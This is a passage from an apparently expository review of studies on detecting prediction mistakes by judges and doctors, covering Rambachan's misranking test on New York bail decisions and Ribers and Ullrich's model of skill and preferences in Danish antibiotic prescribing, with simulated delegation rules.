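Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the model did better because it combines the views of many judges, since an average of many opinions is often better than a single one. They built separate models for individual judges with at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also did better than the real judges, so pooling opinions does not explain the result. They found the same pattern in data from 40 large American counties.

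These results suggest that influences outside the records made judges' decisions worse on balance, at least for preventing missed court dates. Some of those influences may have been useful but outweighed by noise. Others may have served another goal, such as sparing a defendant's children, and would count as noise in this comparison.

Inconsistency explains only part of judges' mistakes. A model of judges' decisions averages out their inconsistency but keeps any habit of giving a recorded characteristic too much or too little weight, and it did much worse than the model of defendants' risk. Judges were least consistent with high-risk defendants. They rarely jailed people at low predicted risk, but they treated some high-risk defendants as dangerous and others with similar predicted risk as safe.

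A model of people's decisions can also help test whether they rely on overly simple rules. In the Danish data, Ribers and Ullrich found that the best model of infections used 369 variables and the best model of prescribing used 406. Doctors' decisions were therefore about as hard to describe as the infections, so oversimplification is probably not the main reason for their errors.

### What it takes to prove a mistake

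None of these tests fully separates mistakes from unusual values. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out which assumptions would make this possible. He defines a systematic prediction mistake as a pattern of decisions that no combination of permitted values and private information could explain if the decision maker's beliefs about risk were accurate. Beliefs are accurate in this sense if they are right on average for people with the same recorded characteristics, so a judge with accurate beliefs can still be wrong about individuals.

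Without further assumptions, almost any pattern of decisions passes this test, for two reasons. First, if every recorded characteristic can affect a judge's values, the judge can have a different cut-off for every kind of defendant. A judge who releases 25-year-olds at 40 percent risk and jails 26-year-olds at 10 percent risk may care much more about the freedom of 25-year-olds. Second, if the missing outcomes can take any value, every jailed defendant might have absconded if released, and the judge might have been able to tell. Both explanations are far-fetched, but the data alone cannot rule them out.

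To deal with the first problem, Rambachan uses an exclusion restriction, the assumption that certain characteristics affect a judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's values. For example, an analyst might accept that judges may be more lenient towards young people than towards older people with the same risk, but assume that a history of missed court dates matters only because it helps predict whether someone will miss another. To choose which characteristics may affect values, analysts can follow earlier research, go by what the law or ethics allows judges to consider, or try several lists and see whether the conclusion changes.

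Rambachan addresses the second problem by using the quasi-random assignment of judges to bound how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, much as in the previous section.

With both assumptions in place, mistakes show up as misranking. Take defendants who are alike in every characteristic that may affect values. The judge then has a single cut-off for all of them, and releases those whose risk seems to be below it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the failure rate in any group of released defendants cannot be above the cut-off, and the failure rate in any group of jailed defendants cannot be below it. Let v stand for the characteristics that may affect values and b for those that affect only beliefs. R(v, b) is the share of released defendants who missed court, and J(v, b) is the largest share of jailed defendants who could have done so. For every v, the decisions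 must satisfy:

highest R(v, b) ≤ lowest J(v, b)

The comparison covers all values of b. Under these assumptions, if the condition fails, the judge has made systematic mistakes. Rambachan proved that the reverse is also true for a broad class of values, so if the condition holds, some combination of values and private information could explain every decision.

#### An example with two groups

Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants of the same age and race, and the analyst assumes that a record of missed court dates does not affect the judge's values.

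| | Have missed court before | Have never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| Released and missed court | 27 (45%) | 8 (10%) |
| Jailed | 40 | 20 |

Nobody knows how many of the 20 jailed defendants in the second column would have missed court, but a more lenient judge's results set an upper limit. That judge received 100 similar defendants with no missed dates and released 95, of whom 10 missed court. Even if all 5 jailed defendants would have missed court too, the total would be 15 of 100. If at most 15 in the first judge's similar group would have missed court, and 8 of those released did, then at most 7 of the 20 in jail, or 35 percent, would have.

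The judge has therefore released people who miss court at a rate of 45 percent and jailed people who would do so at a rate of 35 percent or less. No single cut-off fits both decisions, because it would have to be at least 45 percent to release the first group and at most 35 percent to jail the second. Private information cannot explain the conflict, because both rates describe the groups left after the judge had used it. Even swapping people at random would reduce missed court dates. Jailing 10 randomly chosen people from the 60 and releasing 10 from the 20 would, on average, prevent 4.5 missed dates and add at most 3.5.

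The gap of 10 percentage points is also a rough measure of how serious the mistake is. With a cut-off of 40 percent, each group is on the wrong side by at least 5 points, and moving the cut-off to reduce one group's error increases the other's. Rambachan uses gaps like this to calculate the smallest total loss, and the smallest share of mistaken decisions, that could explain a judge's record.

The test can easily miss mistakes. If the lenient judge had released only 85 people, of whom 9 missed court, up to 24 of the 100 could have missed court if all had been released. At most 16 of the first judge's 20 jailed defendants, or 80 percent, would then have missed court if released, and the same decisions would pass. A judge who passes may be deciding well, or there may be too little information to tell.

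### Results for New York judges

Rambachan applied the test separately to each of the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who together heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Testing judges separately allows their values and private information to vary freely. This is an advantage over the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues, which pools judges and, in Rambachan's view, supports conclusions about mistakes only if all the judges have the same values and private information.

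Rambachan could not practically compare every kind of defendant, because the records contained more than 134,000 combinations of characteristics, with about four cases each. He instead trained a model on people released by other judges and used it to divide defendants into tenths by predicted risk. Grouping cases this way can hide misranking, but it cannot make a correct ranking look wrong. He then checked whether released defendants in the riskier half missed court more often than jailed defendants in the safer half could have if they had been released.

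| Characteristics that may affect judges' values | Judges who failed the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Without the correction, about one of the 25 judges would fail by chance even if none made mistakes, because each test has a 5 percent error rate. The corrected figures are lower bounds, so at least 20 percent of these judges, or five of the 25, made systematic mistakes about the risk of missed court dates. The published version of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) gives the same minimum. The result describes the busiest judges and may not hold for the rest. Prejudice, in the sense of caring less about the freedom of defendants of one race, cannot explain the result, because the test allows judges'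 values to depend on a defendant's race.

The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Suppose one group of defendants has an 80 percent risk of missing court and another has a 20 percent risk, but a judge believes the risks are 67 and 33 percent. The odds of missing court are 16 times as high in the first group, but the judge acts as if they were four times as high. Wherever the data allowed a conclusion, Rambachan found this kind of error between the riskiest and safest tenths of defendants. For every judge who failed, the largest misranking involved the two riskiest or two safest tenths, and most of these cases concerned Black defendants. The Danish doctors also did worst, compared with the model, at the two ends of the range.

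The bounds depend on judges receiving similar defendants, which is one reason for caution. Rambachan's checks supported this assumption for the whole sample and for every subgroup except young Black defendants. However, he found similar results with a different method, which caps the assumed failure rate of jailed defendants at a multiple of the rate among those released.

Judges may also have misjudged ability to pay rather than risk. They often set an amount of bail, so a judge who meant to keep someone in jail could have set an amount that the person was able to pay. When Rambachan extended the test to include beliefs about ability to pay, at least 32 percent of judges failed. Kleinberg and colleagues looked at people released without any bail, whose ability to pay was irrelevant. Among the riskiest 1 percent of them, 59.2 percent missed court, so judges were also releasing very risky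 people outright.

### If the exclusion restriction is wrong

A judge can fail the test because of mistaken beliefs or because the analyst was wrong about the judge's values. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) say in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the results should be read with both possibilities in mind. In the two-group example, suppose most defendants with a history of missed court dates face minor charges, while most of the others face serious ones. A judge might accept a risk of 50 percent for a minor charge and only 30 percent for a serious one. The decisions would then be consistent with accurate beliefs, and they would pass the test if the analyst allowed the judge's values to depend on the charge.

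Analysts can guard against this by adding to the list of characteristics that may affect values, but each addition leaves fewer defendants to compare and makes real mistakes harder to detect. The New York finding holds for all four lists in the table, so it is fairly convincing with respect to race, age and the seriousness of the charge.

Circumstances missing from the records are harder to deal with. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of a defendant's family situation. Family circumstances would undermine their conclusion only if they made defendants more likely to miss court and judges more reluctant to jail them, or had the opposite effect on both. This could be true of a single parent with no childcare on the day of the hearing. A judge who knowingly released many such parents would seem to be misjudging their risk.

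When the exclusion restriction comes from the law, failing the test is informative even if the judge's beliefs are accurate. If no characteristic is allowed to affect a judge's values, a New York judge who fails the test has either misjudged the risk of a missed court date or given weight to something the law excluded. A court may want to act in either case, but better predictions would help only if the judge misjudged the risk.

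### Automating some decisions or all of them

Rambachan also simulated replacing judges with an algorithm and scored the results by the number of missed court dates and needless detentions. Because some outcomes are unknown, he compared the algorithm's worst possible score with the judges' worst possible score, and repeated this for many weights on needless detention.

For the judges who had failed the test, letting the algorithm decide every case improved the worst-case score at most weights. But when a needless detention counted for between 0.3 and 0.8 of a missed court date, it did not improve the score, and in some simulations it made the score as much as 25 percent worse. Another policy used the algorithm only for the riskiest and safest defendants, where the mistakes occurred, and left the other decisions to the judges. Its worst-case score was at least as good as that of the judges'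 own decisions at every weight, and better at some, by up to about 20 percent.

Full replacement can do harm because it also overrules judges where the test found no mistakes. In the middle of the risk range, judges' private information seems worth keeping, at least when their values are close to those used in the score. Replacing judges who had passed the test also lowered the worst-case score at some weights. Ribers and Ullrich found a similar result in Denmark. Letting predicted risk decide every case, with the number of treated infections held constant, raised prescribing by 7.1 percent, whereas their delegation rule reduced it.

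The case for automating only the extremes is strong if the exclusion restriction holds. Otherwise, the algorithm might jail the single parents whom judges had deliberately released, and this would count as an improvement in the score. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the algorithm in every case it decides, while Rambachan and Ludwig expect judges to still make the final decisions. They add that New York substantially changed the conditions for setting bail in 2019, so a court considering such a policy would need to repeat the test on newer cases.

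## Estimating skill and preferences with a model of choice

A test can show that a doctor or judge makes mistakes without showing what that person would do with a forecast. A doctor who learns that a patient's predicted risk of infection is 40 percent may prescribe or wait, depending on the doctor's preference weight and what the examination reveals. To simulate the decision, analysts need to know this preference weight, how much the doctor already learns from the patient's records, and how much the doctor learns at the visit. They can't observe these directly, so they infer them from past decisions using a model of how the doctor chooses.

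### Why prescribing rates are not enough

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) developed the basic approach in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. In their framework, a doctor's skill determines the ROC curve, and the curves for different levels of skill do not cross. The preference weight determines the point on the curve, which is near the top right corner when the weight is close to 0 and near the bottom left when it is close to 1.

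The table shows three invented doctors who each see 100 patients, 38 of them infected. Each doctor's examination produces a reading of 1 for infected patients and 0 for the others, plus a random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 0. Noise is the standard deviation of this error, so a higher number means less skill.

| Doctor | Noise | AUC | Preference weight | Infected treated | Uninfected treated | Prescriptions |
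|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 32 | 42 | 74 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.375 | 23 | 26 | 49 |

B and C write the same number of prescriptions, but C is much less skilled and has a higher weight. A and B have the same weight, but A writes 50 percent more prescriptions. A's examinations are so imprecise that they seldom bring the estimated risk below 30 percent, so A treats most patients to be safe.

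An analyst who assumed that all three were equally skilled would conclude that A cares less about antibiotic resistance than B does. A health ministry might then run a campaign to make A more reluctant to prescribe. If the campaign raised A's weight to 0.375, A would behave like C, and the number of treated infections would fall from 32 to 23. Improving A's diagnoses to B's standard would instead prevent 25 unnecessary prescriptions without leaving any more infections untreated. An analyst who assumed equal preferences would make the opposite error, attributing the difference between A's and C's prescribing to skill when they differ only in their weights.

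Several earlier studies allow either skill or preferences to vary, but not both. When Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges, they assumed that the judges were equally good at recognising risk, though they also looked for evidence against this. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) attributes differences in how often doctors order scans to patients' expected benefits and each doctor's general tendency to test. Chan and colleagues class it as a design that assumes equal skill. Currie and Macleod (2018) let skill vary but assumed equal preferences. They found that doctors whose decisions responded more to a patient's medical condition had better results. But a skilled surgeon who worries so much about complications that he operates on nearly everyone would also respond little to a patient's condition, so his caution would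 look like poor skill under this design.

Chan and colleagues found direct evidence that radiologists differ in skill. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, but they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their preferences. Differences in skill could explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses.

*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* finds a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, among six examiners who classified cases in the parotid, a salivary gland, as malignant or not. It measures skill by d′, the distance between the average readings for malignant and other cases, divided by the noise. The two examiners with the lowest d′, 0.83 and 0.97, were also the most willing to call a case malignant. The best examiner, with a d′ of 2.52, was somewhat reluctant to do so. Six examiners are too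 few to tell us much about doctors in general, but someone who looked only at how often each one diagnosed cancer would have thought they differed only in caution, when they differed in both skill and cut-off.

#### Reading both numbers from one point

One point on the graph can reveal both skill and preferences. The average Danish treatment rates are 60 percent for infected patients and 26 percent for the others. If the readings follow normal distributions, the cut-off for prescribing is 0.64 standard deviations above the average for uninfected patients and 0.25 below the average for infected ones, so the two averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. The model places them 1 unit apart, so the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.1 units.

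A reading exactly at the cut-off is 1.19 times as likely to come from an infected patient as from an uninfected one. Before the examination, the odds of infection are 38 to 62. Multiplying these odds by 1.19 gives a 42 percent probability of infection. A doctor at the cut-off is undecided between prescribing and waiting, so this probability is also the doctor's weight.

The last step depends on the mix of patients. If a clinic had the same two rates but half its patients were infected, the weight would be 0.54. Chan and colleagues could treat the mix as equal across radiologists because their radiologists received cases quasi-randomly. Danish patients get a doctor near their home, so clinics in different neighbourhoods see different patients, and analysts have to estimate each clinic's mix separately.

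### The Danish model

Ribers and Ullrich extended the framework to patients whose recorded risks differ and to doctors with two sources of information. In their model, each patient has a score τ (tau) that summarises the recorded characteristics. The patient's probability of infection is:

P(infected) = Φ(τ)

Φ converts the score into a probability using the normal distribution. A score of 0 means a risk of 50 percent and a score of −0.33 means 37 percent. The formula comes from a model in which a patient's hidden severity equals τ plus a random part with a standard deviation of 1, and the patient has an infection when that severity is above zero.

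Doctors do not see τ. From the patient's recorded characteristics, such as age and medical history, a doctor forms an impression ξ (xi), which equals τ plus an error with standard deviation σ_ξ. If σ_ξ is 0, the doctor reads the record as well as possible. If it is extremely large, the impression is worthless. The doctor also knows the average score at the clinic, τ_c, and how much scores vary there, with standard deviation σ_τ. The best estimate of the patient's score is a compromise between the impression and the clinic average:

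μ = wξ + (1 − w)τ_c, where w = σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ξ²)

The noisier the impression, the smaller w is and the closer the doctor stays to the average. Because μ is still uncertain, the doctor's belief about the risk of infection at this stage is:

r = Φ(μ / √(1 + wσ_ξ²))

Next comes the examination, including the patient's description of the symptoms and any quick tests. It gives a reading η (eta) of the kind in the three-doctor example, equal to 1 for an infected patient or 0 for an uninfected one, plus an error with standard deviation σ_η. The doctor updates the odds of infection by Bayes' rule:

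final odds = r/(1 − r) × exp[(2η − 1) / (2σ_η²)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the reading is if the patient has an infection than if not. The doctor prescribes when the final probability is above β, the preference weight.

Suppose a doctor reads the record, believes the risk is 30 percent, and has a weight of 0.43. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, which equals the weight only by coincidence. An examination finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 1.29, a probability of 56 percent, and the doctor prescribes. A finding with a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability only to 39 percent, so the doctor waits. The doctor needs a ratio of at least 1.76 to prescribe. With examination noise of 1.28, the Danish average, 37 percent of infected patients and 13 percent of uninfected patients at this starting risk would have a reading strong enough for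 a prescription.

### Telling the two kinds of skill apart

A doctor who is good at using records and poor at examinations can have the same overall true and false positive rates as a doctor with the opposite strengths, so these rates are not enough to estimate both kinds of noise. Ribers and Ullrich separated the two by looking at how prescribing varies with recorded risk and the laboratory result together. The invented figures below are the shares of patients who receive a prescription immediately.

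| Doctor uses | Low recorded risk, not infected | Low recorded risk, infected | High recorded risk, not infected | High recorded risk, infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the record | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the examination | 26% | 60% | 26% | 60% |
| Both | 15% | 45% | 40% | 75% |

The first doctor cannot tell infected from uninfected patients whose records suggest the same risk. The second can, but ignores the record. When a doctor uses both the record and an examination, the difference in decisions between patients with low and high recorded risk reflects how well the doctor uses the record, and the difference between infected and uninfected patients reflects the quality of the examination. Infected and uninfected patients can be compared because every patient has a laboratory result.

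#### Estimating each clinic separately

Ribers and Ullrich estimated the model in two steps for each of the 175 clinics. They first adjusted the machine-learning predictions to the clinic by using them to predict its laboratory results with a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a score into a probability. This corrects predictions that are too high, too low or too spread out at that clinic, so the original predictions only need to rank patients correctly. They then converted the adjusted risks into scores and calculated their average and standard deviation.

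The second step uses maximum likelihood to find the values of σ_ξ, σ_η and β that make the doctor's actual decisions most likely. For any trial set of values, the model gives the probability that a patient with a certain score and laboratory result would get a prescription. Analysts cannot know the doctor's impression of each patient, so they average over all the impressions the doctor might have had, giving more weight to the likelier ones. They average over the possible examination readings in the same way. A computer repeats this for every consultation at the clinic, multiplies the probabilities of the decisions the doctor made, and searches for the values that give the largest product.

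All three values can differ between clinics, so a skilled doctor can be either quick or reluctant to prescribe. Rambachan's test for mistakes makes weaker assumptions, since it does not require normal distributions, but it does not give the separate measures of skill needed to simulate each clinic.

### What the estimates show

| | Mean across clinics | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in using recorded characteristics, σ_ξ | 3.01 | 3.64 |
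| Noise in the examination, σ_η | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| Preference weight, β | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Ribers and Ullrich concluded that doctors rely more on the examination than on recorded characteristics. The difference is even larger than it appears from the first two rows, because the two kinds of noise are relative to different amounts of variation. The average readings for infected and uninfected patients are 1 unit apart, while patients' scores at a typical clinic have a standard deviation of only 0.50. An examination with noise of 1.28 has an AUC of 0.71 on its own, nearly as high as the machine-learning model's 0.725. The next table shows what doctors at a clinic with the average mix of patients would believe after reading the record. Each range covers about two thirds of patients, from one standard deviation below the average to one above.

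| Noise in using recorded characteristics | Doctor's belief about the risk of infection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20–57% |
| 1 | 31–46% |
| 3 | 36–41% |
| 5 | 37–40% |

A doctor with noise of 3 or 5 would give almost every patient the same starting risk, and most of the small differences would be errors. Most clinics had estimates between 0 and 3, but 21 percent had estimates above 5, and Ribers and Ullrich describe these clinics as making no particular use of recorded information. The size of this group depends heavily on the cutoff, because a clinic at 3 uses the record hardly more than one at 5. For the same reason, decisions provide little evidence on whether a clinic's noise is 5 or 10, and a few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot. The conclusion that many doctors could learn something from a prediction is therefore much safer than the figure of 3.01.

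A doctor's noise may be high because of limited access to information rather than carelessness. The model's data include household income and family members' hospital stays, which a general practitioner may never have seen. A prediction would still help such a doctor.

Clinics also differ in their preferences. A clinic one standard deviation below the mean weight would prescribe when the risk of infection is above 33 percent, and a clinic one standard deviation above the mean only when the risk is above 53 percent. Some of this variation is due to chance, because the average clinic had only 211 consultations. A rough calculation with the single-signal version of the model gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a clinic's weight. The full model's estimates are probably less precise, but most of the variation is likely to be real. Individual estimates of skill are much less certain. In the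 same calculation, a clinic with true examination noise of 1.1 could easily get an estimate of 0.9 or 1.4, so the skill estimates are too imprecise for a health service to use to rank its doctors.

#### Who has the noisier examinations?

Ribers and Ullrich could link 107 clinics to information about their doctors. Examinations tended to be noisier at clinics with older doctors and more precise at clinics that used the dipstick more often. Ribers and Ullrich highlight both patterns, but both confidence intervals include zero. All the clinic characteristics together explained only 10 percent of the variation in examination noise. This evidence is too weak to justify, for example, aiming a training programme at older doctors.

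#### An earlier version with a different answer

The estimates also depend on how researchers specify the model. In a version from November 2020, Ribers and Ullrich estimated a mean weight of 0.56 and found that more than a third of doctors made no use of recorded information. Giving doctors the predictions reduced simulated prescribing by 25.4 percent in that version but raised it by 3.5 percent in the 2023 version. The later analysis included about 12 percent fewer prescriptions, which seems too small a change to explain the reversal, so the difference probably comes mostly from the modelling.

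A higher weight helps explain the direction. When a prediction shows that a patient's risk is 50 percent, a doctor with a weight of 0.43 prescribes, while one with a weight of 0.56 waits. A ministry that had read only the earlier version could have expected predictions alone to greatly reduce antibiotic use.

The 2023 model closely reproduces how often each clinic prescribed and how often it treated the wrong patients. This fit is only modest support for the model, because the analysts chose three values per clinic to match those same decisions. A more convincing test would be to estimate the model on 2011 consultations and check whether it predicts each clinic's decisions in 2012, especially for patients at low and high recorded risk.

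### Testing the assumptions

#### Independent signals

The model assumes that errors in a doctor's impression of the record are unrelated to errors in the examination. Ribers and Ullrich, for example, treat a dipstick result as independent of the knowledge that older and younger women have different risks. The assumption is plausible for a dipstick, but less so for a conversation with the patient. Suppose the record implies a risk of 30 percent, partly because the patient has had several infections before. If the patient mentions those infections and the doctor mistakes them for new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the doctor's estimate rises to 46 percent and the patient gets a prescription.

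When signals overlap like this, the model counts the same information twice and overstates how much doctors would gain from a prediction. To check for overlap, researchers could record symptoms and dipstick results for a sample of visits. If there is no overlap, these findings should look the same at low and high predicted risk within each group of patients, infected and uninfected.

Even if overlap is common, doctors may not allow for it. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), predictions from an AI system did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The first error makes a simulation that assumes perfect updating too optimistic, whether or not the signals overlap.

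#### Normal distributions

Estimates of preferences depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution. Suppose a doctor with the average Danish rates relies on a single yes-or-no finding instead of a continuous reading, and treats everyone who has it. About 59 percent of the treated patients would have an infection, compared with 25 percent of the untreated ones. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.59 would lead to exactly these decisions. The normal model gives 0.42 because it assumes a particular shape for the ROC curve.

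Differences in recorded risk can narrow the range only to the extent that the doctor uses them. If the true weights were generally higher than the estimates, giving doctors predictions might reduce prescribing. This would reverse one of the study's main results and bring it closer to the 2020 version. The value of β at which a ministry should switch policies could also change.

The existing data allow a partial check. Doctors who use the record need stronger evidence from the examination the lower the recorded risk is, so their decisions at different levels of risk give several points on the ROC curve for the examination. If the normal model is right, one value of σ_η should fit all these points. Researchers could also look for a change that affects preferences but not skill, such as a new national warning about resistance, and check whether each doctor moves along the predicted curve. Asking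 doctors for their cut-offs, as suggested earlier, would provide another comparison.

#### Doctors who know their skill and their patients

The model assumes that doctors know how reliable their own judgement is and how common infection is among the patients they test. If they do not, some of their mistaken beliefs will appear in the estimates as preferences. For example, a doctor with a weight of 0.43 might believe that half of the tested patients have an infection when only 38 percent do. This doctor would prescribe too freely, and the model would estimate the weight as about 0.32.

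A ministry that saw this estimate might try to persuade the doctor to care more about resistance, when telling the doctor how many tests come back positive would be enough. The simulations would also overestimate how much a doctor would prescribe if accurate predictions corrected the doctor's mistaken belief.

A doctor who is overconfident in the examination gives too little weight to recorded risk, and this may appear in the model as noise in the doctor's use of the record. The simulation then replaces the noisy impression with the prediction, on the assumption that the doctor will use it properly. In practice, the doctor may ignore the prediction, just as they ignored the record.

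Both problems are easy to study if doctors cooperate. Each doctor could write down a probability of infection for a few hundred patients before the laboratory results arrive. If only 40 percent of the patients given a 60 percent chance are infected, the doctors' beliefs are wrong. Researchers could also send randomly chosen clinics their own infection rates. A change in prescribing would suggest that the doctors had not known these rates, though the doctors might also be responding to feeling watched.

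#### Predictions that rank patients correctly

Ribers and Ullrich assume only that the algorithm ranks patients correctly by risk, not that it gets each patient's risk right. The 2020 version required predictions to be unbiased, and for nearly all doctors, statistical tests did not reject this assumption. But with about 200 patients per clinic, such tests would miss fairly large errors.

Errors in the algorithm's ranking make doctors look worse at using records than they are. Suppose the algorithm misses a pattern in patients' histories that doctors recognise. A doctor who acts on the pattern will seem to ignore recorded risk and to have learned something useful from the examination. The model will then overestimate σ_ξ and underestimate σ_η. It will also overestimate the share of clinics that barely use recorded characteristics and the benefit of giving doctors the predictions.

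One check is to train a better algorithm, for example with notes from electronic health records, and re-estimate the model. If σ_ξ falls substantially, part of the apparent noise came from the original algorithm. Analysts would have to exclude information that doctors collect during the visit from the new predictions, or they would no longer be measuring only the use of recorded characteristics.

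#### One preference weight at each clinic

The model gives each clinic a single weight for all patients and all days. Most Danish clinics have one doctor, but the others have several. If two partners are equally good at examining patients, with noise of 1.0, but have weights of 0.25 and 0.60, pooling their decisions makes the clinic appear to have noise of about 1.3. The estimated noise is also too high if a single doctor prescribes more freely on Fridays because the laboratory is slower over the weekend. In both cases, inconsistent preferences are mistaken for poor skill, and analysts who rely on the simulation may then conclude that better information is the remedy.

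A doctor may also have good reasons to treat frail patients at a lower risk than healthy ones. Frailty is partly visible in the records, so this could distort the estimate of how well the doctor uses them. Records that identify the prescriber would solve the first problem. Analysts could address the second by estimating separate weights for a few broad patient groups, such as those over and under 75, but they would have to pool clinics or use only the largest ones.

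#### Patients who are equally hard to diagnose

The model sets the gap between the average examination readings of infected and uninfected patients at 1 unit for every clinic. If one clinic's infected patients have unusually clear symptoms, its doctor will appear more skilled than an equally able colleague with harder cases. This affects any comparison of skill between clinics, including the link between skill and doctors' age. It does not affect simulations in which each doctor keeps the same patients and examines them as before, because difficult cases limit the doctor equally in the simulation and in the original data.

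Differences in difficulty could arise because doctors choose whom to test. To look for them, Ribers and Ullrich divided clinics by whether they had more or fewer positive tests than the predicted risks implied. If doctors were choosing patients based on signs missing from the records, the bacteria might also differ between the two groups. *E. coli* accounted for 72 percent of infections at clinics with more positive tests than expected and 70 percent at the others. Resistance to the usual drugs and use of the dipstick were also similar. The largest exception to these similarities was ciprofloxacin, which made up 2 percent of first prescriptions in one group and 4 percent in the other. These results make strong selection less likely, but patients with the same bacteria can describe their symptoms very differently.

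Observing the same patients with different doctors would be more informative. Huang and Ullrich (2024), in *Provider Effects in Antibiotic Prescribing*, studied patients who had to change doctors because their physician left practice. They found that practice style explained 49 percent of the differences between providers in overall antibiotic use, and 83 percent for second-line drugs. The study measured how much doctors prescribe and did not separate skill from preferences, but such departures could also be used to test the estimates of skill. If a clinic's examination noise changes when a new doctor takes over the same patients, the old estimate at least partly reflected the doctor. If it stays the same through many such changes, the patients are the more likely explanation.

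## Simulating the policies and reading the results

Once analysts have estimated each clinic's skill and preference weight, they can simulate what its doctors would do with better information or a different weight. To simulate a policy that takes decisions away from doctors, they need only the predictions, the past decisions and the laboratory results. In both cases, they assume that somebody has the authority to carry out the policy and that people comply.

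| Policy | Who decides | What the simulation assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | The rule, for every patient | Doctors carry out every decision, including those they think are wrong |
| Delegation rule | The rule at low and high predicted risk, the doctor in between | Doctors give way at the extremes and otherwise decide as they did before |
| Prediction alone | The doctor | Doctors understand the prediction and combine it correctly with the examination |
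| Incentives alone | The doctor | A tax or campaign raises every doctor's preference weight by the intended amount |
| Prediction with incentives | The doctor | Doctors use the prediction correctly and the incentive works as intended |

A health ministry could adopt a threshold rule only if it had the power to overrule doctors. Giving doctors the prediction requires no such power, but the gain then depends on how well they use it. A delegation rule needs authority over only some cases, and someone other than a doctor could apply it. Ribers and Ullrich suggest telemedicine services or pharmacies. They cite a 2019 British trial in which people could get an antibiotic without seeing a doctor, after reporting their symptoms and taking a dipstick test. The trial could not show whether the right patients got the drug, because nobody established who had an infection.

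In other settings, the person chooses which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) examines such arrangements, for example a partly self-driving car whose driver decides when to let the system take over. To simulate them, analysts must predict which cases the person would hand over and what the person would do with the rest. The Danish delegation rule is simpler to simulate because fixed cut-offs divide the cases.

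### The delegation rule

Ribers and Ullrich simulated the delegation rule on all 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012. Patients with a predicted risk of 0.320 or less waited for the laboratory result, and those at 0.601 or more received a prescription at once. The simulation kept the doctor's actual decision for everyone in between.

Prescribing fell by 8.1 percent, or about 1,530 prescriptions, with no change in the number of infections treated at the first visit. Overprescribing, meaning prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection, fell by 20.3 percent. The rule left 52.8 percent of cases to doctors and reversed 15.0 percent of all decisions. In the remaining 32.2 percent, it made the same decision as the doctor.

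The published totals are detailed enough to work out roughly where the gain came from.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Share infected | Decisions reversed | Infected among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.320 or less | 16,980 | 20% | 4,390 prescriptions withheld | 1,820 (41%) |
| Between the cut-offs | 25,560 | 44% | None | None |
| 0.601 or more | 5,870 | 72% | 2,870 prescriptions added | 1,820 (63%) |

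Patients at low predicted risk who received a prescription from their doctor had an infection about twice as often as the low-risk group as a whole, because the doctors had often noticed something relevant. The rule does not use that information, and it delays treatment for 1,820 infected people. It still needs fewer prescriptions to treat the same number of infections, because the high-risk patients whom doctors had left waiting were infected even more often. Treating 1,820 infections took 4,390 prescriptions among low-risk patients and only 2,870 among high-risk patients.

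A ministry could adopt one half of the rule without the other. Prescribing automatically at high risk treats 1,820 more infections but adds 2,870 prescriptions, an improvement if the preference weight, β, is below about 0.63. Withholding prescriptions at low risk is an improvement only if β is above about 0.41. With a β of 0.3, automatic prescribing at high risk would score about 960 on its own, compared with 460 for the full rule. A ministry that cares mainly about prompt treatment should therefore leave decisions about low-risk patients to their doctors.

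#### Why the doctors stay involved

The gain disappears when the algorithm makes every decision without doctors. The pure threshold rule mentioned earlier, which uses a single cut-off of 0.405, treats as many infections as the doctors did, but it reverses 39.7 percent of their decisions, raises total prescribing by 7.1 percent and increases overprescribing by 17.9 percent. The pattern was the same with predictions from LASSO, a simpler method that selects a limited number of variables. With those predictions, the delegation rule reduced prescribing by 7.0 percent and the pure threshold rule increased it by 11.3 percent. Ribers and Ullrich (2024) also concluded in the published version of the study, *Complementarities between Algorithmic and Human Decision-making*, that full automation did not improve on the doctors' decisions.

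When a model handles the cases it is sure about and leaves the rest to a person, the person may be even less reliable than the model on those remaining cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that, in general, analysts cannot tell from the predictions alone which of the two is better in a given group of cases, even if both are well calibrated. They need data that link both sets of predictions to outcomes. In Denmark, they had the doctors' decisions and the laboratory results for the same patients. A health service without such data has no good reason to copy the Danish cut-offs.

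#### Prescriptions after the first visit

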